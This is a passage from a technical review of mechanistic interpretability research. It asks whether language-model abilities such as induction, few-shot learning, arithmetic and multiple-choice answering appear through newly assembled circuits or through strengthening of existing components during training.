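Xu found even more replacement among induction heads. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the first group to pass the threshold or the final group were in both. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head's rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo-1B, the overlap was low only because other heads joined later.

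Some of the heads that lost their induction pattern became attention sinks, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others began to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing these still harmed performance. A list of heads based on the induction pattern alone therefore misses part of the mechanism.

Models therefore form new components and lose old ones without gaining or losing an ability, as Bayazit and colleagues also found for features. A new head supports assembly only if it appears at the right time and changes what the model can do. Determining whether two circuits with different heads are the same mechanism requires separate tests.

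### Arithmetic as a growing collection of rules

Arithmetic was one of the original examples of an emergent ability. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four fully trained models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It used numbers small enough to be single tokens, so the models did not have to write the answer digit by digit.

They found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the later MLP layers apply many rough rules rather than a general procedure of the kind taught in school. One neuron, for instance, raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to numbers within a certain interval. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because several of these rules raise it.

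In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the performance on each operation, and 91 per cent of them matched a simple rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less.

To study how these rules develop, the researchers used Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final model's rule neurons that were already present grew gradually. At each checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of all the rule neurons' contribution to performance. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so the model did not seem to rely on a different mechanism earlier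 in this period.

This supports gradual growth after the onset, but not at the onset itself. Nikankin and colleagues began at step 23,000 because it was their earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. They also counted a neuron as following a rule when the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers, so a neuron whose response slowly became more precise would look new when it crossed that threshold.

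A collection of rules can also produce sudden successes without any large change inside the model. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a lead of 2 in score, and each rule that fits the correct answer adds 0.25 to the correct answer's score. With seven such rules the model is still wrong, and with nine it is right. Each rule may be new, as in assembly, but the ability depends on a total that grows gradually. Accuracy rises steeply if most questions need about the same number of rules, and slowly if the number varies widely.

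### From copying to recognising a task

In-context learning also includes few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and the model has to continue the pattern. After "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", for example, it should answer "slow". An induction head is little help here, because the answer does not appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts for the same task. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's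 function-vector score.

In 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, more than removing function-vector heads did.

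The sudden formation of induction heads is therefore weaker evidence about few-shot learning than it first seemed. Yin and Steinhardt followed induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept increasing gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually.

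Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no head change in the opposite direction. They offer two possible explanations. Induction may be an early version of the more advanced function-vector mechanism, which eventually replaces it in these heads. Or function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, which makes their attention more varied and lowers their induction scores.

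The first explanation does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is difficult to reconcile with the finding that removing these heads still lowers accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

A head that changes its function is hard to classify as either assembly or strengthening, because an existing component starts computing something new and that new effect then grows over most of the training run. The researchers removed heads only from fully trained models, so the early improvement in few-shot accuracy may still have depended on induction.

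### A circuit whose parts form in order

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a fuller mechanism for one kind of few-shot learning. Each line of the prompt contains a sentence and a label, such as "foo" for sentences about food and "bar" for film reviews. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn their meaning from the prompt. In three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the researchers traced four parts:

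- Writer heads add information about each sentence's class to the hidden state at its label.
- Reader heads, acting at the end of the prompt, attend to labels whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy them.
- A gate controls whether the readers look at the labels. If no label has occurred twice, they mostly attend to the first token and copy little.
- Brake heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

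Gao and Gao then tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models to see in what order these abilities appear. Each prompt had four examples, with either two labels used twice each or four labels used once each.

| Behaviour | 1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that occurs twice | From the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
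| Usually gives no label if none occurs twice | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Prefers the label of the matching class when none occurs twice | Never, up to 4 trillion tokens | By 630 billion tokens |

They conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order, and that the smaller model never develops the readers. The order is plausible because a gate has nothing to control until the model can copy labels, and readers cannot match classes until the writers have recorded them. If other abilities also develop in a fixed order, the appearance of the early parts could signal that the ability will follow.

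The evidence that the readers are missing is indirect. Gao and Gao inferred the stages from the models' outputs and from removing the heads that detect repeated labels, without tracing the readers. They used 30 prompts per measurement, so the larger model's accuracy of 67 per cent when it first showed a preference for the matching class has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The test also used prompts on which the gate is normally closed. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose readers the researchers had traced, gave a label on only 10 per cent of such prompts, so a model could have readers and still do badly on the test.

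Whether a part forms also depends on the training data. When Gao and Gao trained models with 3.4 million parameters on a similar task, the ability appeared abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps. No gate formed when the examples always predicted the answer. In another version, the answer was unpredictable whenever no label occurred twice. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four formed a gate.

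### The same parts at every size

Gao and Gao compared fully trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and found no parts missing from the smaller ones. They tested whether the models could follow labels whose meanings had been swapped, such as "food" for sentences about animals and "animal" for sentences about food. This ability had seemed to require scale because Jerry Wei and colleagues had found it only in large models in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Small models tend to go by what the words normally mean.

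Gao and Gao gave each model the same prompts with normal and with swapped labels. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. They call the part of the margin that follows the examples R, and the part that follows the usual meaning of the words P. With normal labels the two pull in the same direction and the margin is R + P. With swapped labels they oppose each other and it is R − P. From the two margins the researchers could calculate both parts:

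| Parameters | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Margin with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The smallest model gives the two labels almost exactly equal probability, while the largest gives the correct label nearly three times the probability of the other. Both parts grow with model size, but R grows faster, so the examples come to influence the answer more than word meaning does.

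Removing heads one at a time showed readers, brakes and a working gate in all four models. The total effect of the readers grew from 2.1 to 5.9 in units of the margin, and that of the heads that hold back word meaning grew from 1.7 to 4.0. Gao and Gao conclude that the ability appears without any new component, and suggest that researchers measure how existing parts change in strength before looking for a part that small models lack.

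This is among the clearest evidence for strengthening, because it covers an ability tied to scale and identifies the parts whose strength changes. However, the totals add up the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they leave out any interaction between heads. The researchers also searched only the upper part of each model. The parts could still have formed suddenly, either at some size below 0.6 billion parameters or early in the training of every model.

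The smallest Qwen3 model has readers even though it is smaller than the OLMo-2 model that appeared to lack them, so size alone can't explain the OLMo-2 result. The two families also differ in training and in the prompts used to test for readers.

### Choosing an answer and choosing its letter

Symbol binding, the step of matching an answer to its letter, may explain part of the MMLU onset. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is correct and then find its letter. A model that knows the answer but cannot do the second step performs no better than chance.

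*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated the two steps with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four options. The fully trained models could all name the colour when asked directly, so their mistakes on the multiple-choice version came from the format. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored near chance on the multiple-choice version at training step 80,000 and close to 100 per cent at step 100,000. It learned to match answers to their letters while its results on harder multiple-choice tests were still poor.

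The researchers traced how finished models choose a letter. In one experiment, they asked the instruction-tuned version of this OLMo model the same question twice, with the correct option under a different letter each time. Replacing the hidden state at the last position in layer 24 with the one from the other prompt changed the letter the model chose. A single attention head accounted for this effect. A few heads in later layers then raised the chosen letter's score further.

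To compare checkpoints, the researchers applied the readout to hidden states at each layer, which shows how strongly each layer favours each letter. At step 100,000, the correct letter was only slightly ahead. The gap widened greatly with more training, so the ability kept strengthening after accuracy was almost perfect. The researchers did not patch the early checkpoints, so this comparison does not show whether the heads involved were new when the ability first appeared.

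In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found evidence that models answering multiple-choice questions choose an option before they bind it to its letter. They trained probes on two finished models, one Llama and one Qwen, to predict the answers to school science questions. They then rearranged the letters without changing the order of the options. Right after the last option, the probes could identify which option was correct, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter, but not the option's position.

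Patching the hidden state along the directions the probes had found had almost no effect right after the last option, but a strong effect at the last token before the answer. A probe can read the early choice, but this test did not show that the model uses it in that form. Wong and colleagues did not study training checkpoints, so the order of the steps within one answer does not show which step models learn first.

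Symbol binding could keep MMLU accuracy at chance while knowledge improves. Suppose that a model can identify the correct option on a share k of questions, can bind options to letters on a share b, and guesses among four letters when either step fails. If the two are independent, its accuracy is

kb + (1 − kb)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75kb.

With k = 0.4 and b = 0, accuracy is 25 per cent, and doubling the model's knowledge would not change it. If b rises to 1, accuracy jumps to 55 per cent with no new knowledge. The average probability of the correct letter would also stay at chance until binding began to work. In Du and colleagues' models, that probability stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

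Binding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GSM8K has the same threshold but doesn't use answer letters. The colour questions could be used to test how much binding contributes. If binding held MMLU back, accuracy on the colour questions should rise above chance at the same loss as accuracy on MMLU. If the models could already answer the colour questions at a higher loss, the delay on MMLU must have come from the knowledge or reasoning its questions require.

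## Tests of whether two circuits are the same mechanism

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models can keep solving a task while the attention heads that perform it change. Whether such a change counts as a new mechanism depends on the criterion for calling two circuits the same. A claim that a model assembled a new mechanism therefore needs to state that criterion, as well as provide data from before and after the ability's onset.

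### Three rules for sameness

Under a component rule, two circuits are the same mechanism if they use the same heads, MLP layers and connections. Under an algorithm rule, they are the same if they carry out the same steps, even with different components. Under an interchange rule, they are the same if one circuit can continue from the other's internal states and still give the right answer.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains all ten values. It can sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can also look for duplicates, because ten numbers without a duplicate must include every value. Imagine three checkpoints that all do this perfectly:

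| Checkpoint | Heads | Method | Where it stores the intermediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 7 | Sorts | In one set of directions |
| B | 4 and 9 | Sorts | In a different set of directions |
| C | 3 and 7 | Looks for duplicates | It has no sorted list |

The component rule matches A with C, and the algorithm rule matches A with B. The interchange rule's result depends on where researchers make the swap. Halfway through the computation, no pair passes, because A's later layers cannot use B's sorted list and C does not produce one. In the last layer, where each checkpoint holds only the yes-or-no answer, all three pairs pass if the checkpoints store "yes" and "no" in the same way.

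In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used this task to test a version of the algorithm rule. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each that used the same method but had different weights and architectures. All of them were at least 96 per cent accurate, so it is hard to tell them apart by their outputs.

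Sun and Toneva compare two models by checking whether each model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of hidden states are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If the variant is closer only about half the time, the score is near 1 and the models appear to share a method. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

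The intermediate score for the sorting models reflects real differences among them, such as whether they sort in ascending or descending order. Sun and Toneva define sameness relative to a chosen level of detail, so whether the models use the same algorithm depends on that choice. Researchers comparing checkpoints would have to choose the level in advance, because any two checkpoints differ when described in enough detail.

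The score also worked on trained models. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which had found different circuits in the two families. Using the score to compare models before and after an ability's onset would be harder, because the variants are made by altering components outside the circuit, and a model performing at chance has no reliable circuit.

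### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different components necessarily use different mechanisms. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target, the kind of copying that induction heads do. The procedure is the same for rare and common words.

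The researchers extracted circuits for four ranges of word frequency and for a mixture of all four. They did this three times with fresh words in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits. To extract a circuit, they went through the model's connections one by one and replaced the information each one carried with information from an altered prompt that lacked the repetition. If the output barely changed, they left the connection out. In the largest model, about 2.8 per cent of some 80,000 connections remained.

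The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger, and circuits for the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits for different ranges. But repeated extractions for the same range differed from each other about as much as circuits for different ranges did. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three extractions for the same range.

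One reason is that a model may have two redundant routes for the same information. Either route is dispensable while the other remains, so the extraction keeps whichever it tests last. Two extractions can then return different circuits from an unchanged model.

A transfer test can show whether such differences matter. The researchers ran the circuit for one frequency range on prompts from another, with every connection outside the circuit carrying information from an altered prompt. In the three models for which they report this comparison, circuits were on average only about 2 percentage points less accurate on other ranges than on their own. Transfer was more uneven in the largest model, where rare-word circuits were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words but common-word circuits were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rare ones. Rare-word circuits contain more connections, including many of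 those in the common-word circuits.

A second version of the test starts from the strict core, the connections found in all five conditions, and adds connections that the researchers describe as unique to one condition. They then calculate

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the same condition.

An efficiency well below 1 would indicate specialised connections. In the largest model the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, giving an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency in any model was 0.81. However, these gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, while Bayat Makou and colleagues report elsewhere that connections unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have included connections that several conditions share, which makes high transfer less surprising.

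The shared connections themselves are better evidence. In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, the connections found in three or more of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. So one set of connections is enough for both rare and common words. The strict core recovered much less, from 71 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest, as we would expect if the models have redundant routes.

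The researchers also replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with that from a prompt in another frequency range, and checked whether the model then predicted the second prompt's target. In the four larger models this worked at least 94 per cent of the time, and equally well within and between ranges. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which in all four models was one of the last four. By then the hidden state may already contain the answer, so the swap would succeed even if the model had found the answer differently in each range.

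### Why scoring whole components hides the differences

In many circuit studies, when researchers score a circuit, they keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one belongs to the circuit. Suppose one extracted circuit includes only the connection from head 1 to head 5, and another includes only the connection from head 1 to head 6. This method restores all of head 1's outgoing connections in both, so the two circuits behave identically and each looks more complete than it is.

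Bayat Makou and colleagues found that scoring whole components raised the strict core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where the core alone is only about 12 per cent accurate. Whole-component scoring would have hidden both that the core is incomplete and that different sets of connections can complete it. The same problem could affect a comparison of circuits from before and after an ability appears. If two old heads become connected, a test that always restores all of their connections cannot isolate the new one.

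The study's main weakness is that it has no positive control, a case in which the circuits are known to use different mechanisms. The researchers tried a reversed copying task, but the models got every answer wrong. High transfer is therefore less conclusive, because the test has not been shown to detect a known difference. They also studied only one simple task in finished models and left training checkpoints to future work.

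### The same components in unrelated tasks

Different tasks can also have circuits with nearly the same components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five fully trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its examples.

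They then checked whether the circuits were consistent across examples and specific to their tasks. With heads and whole MLP layers as the components, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With individual neurons as the components, the difference was 29.4 points, but the median consistency was only 3.9 per cent.

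Overlap also depended on the method researchers used to find the circuits. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. Under the component rule, two circuits for addition found by different methods would often count as less similar than a circuit for addition and one for an unrelated task.

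In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Such components may do general work that almost any task needs, so finding them both before and after an ability's onset is weak evidence that the mechanism for that particular task already existed.

### Ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B

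Li and Subramani also tracked attention heads and MLP layers through the training of OLMo-2-1B. Eight of their checkpoints come from the main stage, which used about 4 trillion tokens. The other two follow a final stage, which added about 51 billion tokens of selected text while the learning rate fell.

At each checkpoint they measured the share of an example's circuit made up of components that were selected for at least 95 per cent of the task's examples. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for the rest of the main stage of training the share for addition was between 7 and 19 per cent. The measure compares examples of one task at one checkpoint, so the decline does not show how much the circuits changed between checkpoints.

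The high overlap early in training does not show that the model had a mechanism for these tasks either. The method selects the top 10 per cent of components even when the model cannot do the task, and a model early in training may process nearly every prompt with the same few components. The later decline in overlap could mean that the model began to treat different examples differently, or that the estimates of influence became noisier.

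Removing the circuits could not settle the matter, because accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance for most of the main stage. On addition it was still about 2 per cent just before the final stage, so removing any set of components could lower it by at most 2 points. The final stage then raised accuracy sharply:

| Task | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 37% |
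| Easier science questions | 27% | 60% |
| Copying the colour of an object from a passage | 38% | 98% |

Li and Subramani suggest that the selected text contained more material resembling these tasks, although the change in learning rate could also have contributed. The final stage added only about 1 per cent more training tokens. Such a quick gain would be easier to explain if the model already had much of the necessary machinery, but it could also have formed new connections during that stage. We cannot tell which happened from the main-stage checkpoints.

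Even after the jump, the circuits were hard to interpret. On the colour task, removing a circuit with up to 30 per cent of the components reduced accuracy from 93–98 per cent to about 29 per cent, while removing the same number of random components reduced it to 38–63 per cent. With the smaller circuits, random removal did as much damage as removing the circuit. The model has only 272 components, so losing even a few can disrupt it generally.

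### Whether early features can do a later model's work

Researchers can compare two versions of a model more directly by exchanging activations between them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used this method to study how language models keep track of the things a text describes. The original circuit persisted in three fine-tuned models and did the same job, with some additional components. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that removing the original heads for the indirect-object task had a larger effect after fine-tuning. Both results support the view that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms, but the models already had working circuits beforehand, so the results concern how an ability improves rather than how it first appears.

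Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, compared checkpoints from pretraining. They studied three Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that fill in missing words. At eight checkpoints and six layers of each model, they approximated the output of an MLP layer as

b + z₁u₁v₁ + z₂u₂v₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each v is a direction, and the matching u measures how strongly that direction is present in the text at hand. The researchers call these directions concepts, though they need not mean anything to a person. Each z lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the concept to keep. They chose the z values to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as little as possible, inserted the approximation into the model, and tested it on new text.

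The median selection kept 6.6 per cent of the maximum total weight and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A layer that contributes little to a prediction can lose most of its output without much effect, because the residual stream carries the output of the other layers past it. These results therefore do not necessarily mean that the model concentrates its knowledge in a few concepts.

To compare concepts across training, the researchers trained a map to translate an earlier checkpoint's concepts into those of the final checkpoint, then inserted the translated concepts into the final model. If this preserves the model's predictions, the earlier concepts are functionally sufficient, meaning that they can replace the later ones. The median loss of accuracy was 2.7 percentage points. Excluding the final checkpoint's own concepts, the latest concepts disturbed the model's predictions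 only about 4 per cent less than the earliest ones.

This could mean that the early models already had most of what the final models use, as strengthening predicts. But the translated activations were no closer to the real ones than the layer's average activation was, with a median error of 1.006 compared with 1 for the average. The final model may simply work despite inaccurate activations in one layer. A flexible map can also add structure that the earlier checkpoint lacked, as Bernas and colleagues acknowledge.

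The study does not identify when any ability begins. It tests one predicted token per passage of general text and does not follow individual concepts across checkpoints. The earliest checkpoints of its Pythia models are from steps 1,000 and 10,000, by which time Pythia has usually begun to learn agreement. To test an ability's onset, researchers would have to apply the method to a task the earlier model cannot do, then compare the results with those for an untrained model's concepts, using an equally flexible map.

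### What a before-and-after comparison needs

To support assembly, researchers have to show that something was missing before the onset, when extraction works worst. Instead of extracting a circuit from a model at chance, they can find the circuit after the onset and measure the same connections at earlier checkpoints. They need a continuous measure, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. If a connection raises this difference by 1.5 after the onset, an earlier effect of 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.05, would point to strengthening. An earlier effect of 0.00 with the same margin would fit assembly but would not rule out a precursor with less than about a thirtieth of the final strength.

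Extracting the circuit several times at the later checkpoint would show which connections are stable, and removing those connections should harm performance on the task more than on unrelated tasks. If researchers also compare circuits from two checkpoints that can both do the task, the difference between them has to exceed the variation between extractions from one checkpoint. The two checkpoints should be close together, with the same data mixture and no abrupt change in the learning rate between them.

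A connection can be new even though the step it performs is old, because the earlier model may have done that step elsewhere. Researchers can test for this by inserting an intermediate result from the earlier model into the later one. If the later model's remaining layers then give the right answer, the earlier model could already compute that result, and only what follows it can be new. If they don't, the earlier model may still have computed the result but represented it along different directions. Researchers therefore need to translate between the two models' activations with a map fitted on unrelated text, so that the map cannot learn the task itself.

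The whole procedure should also detect a difference when there is one. Hand-written networks that sort or count by different methods would test this, since their outputs agree and their methods are known.

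## Moving attention patterns from after the onset to before it

Researchers can test whether a particular change between two checkpoints produced an ability by copying that change into the earlier checkpoint. Comparing the checkpoints' circuits does not show which change was responsible, because many things change between them. In small Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of a few heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance.

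### Fifty training runs

The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. Nine of every ten runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which repeated Pythia's training with new random seeds.

Baherwani and colleagues tested four abilities, mostly with one prompt for each:

- Copying: the prompt gives a string and then repeats all but its last token, which the model has to supply.
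- Repetition: a word split into "atten" and "tion" occurs once, "atten" occurs again, and the model has to complete it.
- Pattern completion: the model has to give the next number in a numbered list.
- Indirect object: the model has to choose "Mary" in the sentence about John giving something to Mary.

They count an ability as acquired if the correct token is the model's top prediction at the end of training. To find when this first happened, they test a checkpoint halfway through training, then move to an earlier one if the answer is right or a later one if it is wrong, and repeat. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they say held in practice. If a model fails at step 19,000 and first succeeds at step 20,000, they put the point of emergence at 19,500.

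All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying prompt, but some smaller models never did. On all the tasks, larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among runs of the same size. This adds to Zhao and colleagues' finding that such runs differ in whether they succeed.

One prompt is a narrow test of an ability. When Baherwani and colleagues tried a second copying prompt, only seven of the ten largest models solved both. Benchmark averages don't show this kind of variation. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training runs of the same model size usually reach very similar accuracy but agree only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

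The probability of the correct token stayed very low until the point of emergence, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that emergence comes from discontinuous metrics, since probability is continuous. But probability can rise sharply even when the model's underlying scores change steadily. If the correct token has only one serious competitor, and the difference between their scores rises from −6 to −4, −2, 0 and 2, its probability goes from 0.002 to 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The checkpoints were also widely spaced, which could hide gradual change.

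### How the transfer works

An attention head's output is the product SV. The matrix S is the attention pattern, and V contains the information that the head can copy from each position. The transfer replaces S and leaves V alone:

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that answers correctly, and save the attention pattern S′ of every head.
2. Run the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, but make one head compute S′V instead of SV. All the weights still come from the earlier checkpoint.
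3. Record how much the probability of the correct token changes, and repeat this for every head.
4. Discard attention sinks, then keep the 16 heads with the largest gains.
5. Impose the patterns of these heads together.

The gain grew with the number of heads whose patterns were moved, so no single head accounted for the jump. In the copying task, two heads attended almost evenly to all positions before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy. In the indirect-object task, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and shifted most of it to "Mary" afterwards.

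*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* used a similar method to compare the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with two fine-tuned versions of it. Replacing the outputs of one group of Llama's heads with those from the fine-tuned models was enough to raise its performance to their level. A head's output depends on both where it attends and what it copies, so that experiment could not separate the two, as replacing only the attention pattern does.

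### What a successful transfer means

The result suggests that the earlier model's heads could already copy suitable information and its later layers could already turn that information into an answer, but the heads did not yet attend to the right positions. This is close to the case in which old components become newly connected.

An attention pattern taken from after the onset contains the results of other computations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that restoring one component also brings in the work of the layers before it. In the copying task, when the imposed pattern points to the right token, the earlier model only has to copy it, so its success does not show that it could have found the token itself.

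Some indirect evidence suggests that the earlier model could do part of the search. Baherwani and colleagues selected 16 heads by their individual effects, including the head that attends to the previous token. Its pattern should help most if later heads can already use its output to find a match. But the researchers did not trace this route, so the head could have affected the answer in another way.

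The selection of heads also makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers ranked heads by their effect on one prompt and then tested the best 16 on that same prompt. They do not report a comparison with 16 randomly chosen patterns. In the seven largest models that solved both copying prompts, the top-16 lists for the two prompts shared six heads on average, when chance would give one or two. But the overlap ranged from ten heads down to two, so in one run the lists were hardly more alike than random ones.

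Testing heads individually can also miss some that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that works only when it receives the right input from two others. Restoring either input alone has no effect, so a ranking by individual effects would leave out both of the components that supply them.

Many of the heads with the largest effects were turning into attention sinks, so the researchers removed every head whose attention to the first token had increased from all positions. But a head that becomes a sink may stop adding irrelevant information, which could help the correct answer, so some of the original jump may have come from these heads. Heads commonly become sinks during training. Xu found no sinks in the fifth layer of Pythia-1B at step 3,000, but seven of its eight heads were sinks by step 10,000.

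The transfer also doesn't show how long before the jump the rest of the model could use the pattern. The parts that use it could have formed only a few hundred steps earlier. Transferring the same patterns to much earlier checkpoints would test this, although a head may represent information differently at those checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues also trained some 160-million-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, which would allow a much finer comparison, but they report no transfers in those models.

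One model can also learn to solve two copying prompts at different times. If the whole mechanism formed at once and worked equally well on both prompts, the model should learn to solve them at the same time. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model may learn how to copy at one point in training and when to copy at other points. A copying mechanism that strengthens gradually would also explain the difference, because it would overcome weak rival predictions earlier than strong ones.

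### Tasks with a known correct pattern

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks that do.

The first is a sparse linear map. The input x is a string of S bits, and the output is Ax mod 2, where A is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones with s ones in each row. If a row has ones in columns 2, 5 and 11, the corresponding output bit is the parity of input bits 2, 5 and 11. The model has to learn which input bits to attend to for each output bit.

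With 16 bits and three ones per row, the loss stayed flat for long periods between drops, and each drop corresponded to learning one row of A. In one case, two heads went from almost uniform attention to the correct pattern for a row within 500 training steps. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

Models could learn every map on 8 bits. On 16 bits, maps that used about half the input were hard to learn, and on 32 bits almost no model learned the map within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all 32. The number of possible patterns may help explain this, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

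The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change according to a rule. Each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model sees a succession of rows and has to work out which of up to 256 rules produced them. The correct attention pattern is always the same small window, but longer rows make it harder to find. Models learned the task with rows of up to 256 cells, though the plateau before learning grew with row length. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. Some of this delay could come from the training setup, which kept the number of tokens per step constant and so used fewer examples per step when the rows were longer.

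They then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions throughout training. On a 16-bit linear map with eight ones per row, models trained with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000 steps, while those without it had made almost no progress in 10,000. With cellular automata, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. This is good evidence that finding the right positions was the slow part of learning both tasks.

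The experiments also suggest why larger language models learn some abilities earlier. Adding attention heads improved performance on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance for a useful pattern to form. On the linear map, even 128 heads that each handled a single number were enough. Cellular automata needed larger heads, which also have to carry information about the rule. More layers helped with many rules but hurt on the linear map, where models with 8 or 12 layers failed. Size alone therefore does not make attention patterns easier to learn.

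Other architectures can have different bottlenecks. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on cellular automata. In both tasks, the correct positions are fixed in advance, while an induction head has to find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues say that attention patterns that vary with the text may behave differently.

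### Why attention improves slowly at first

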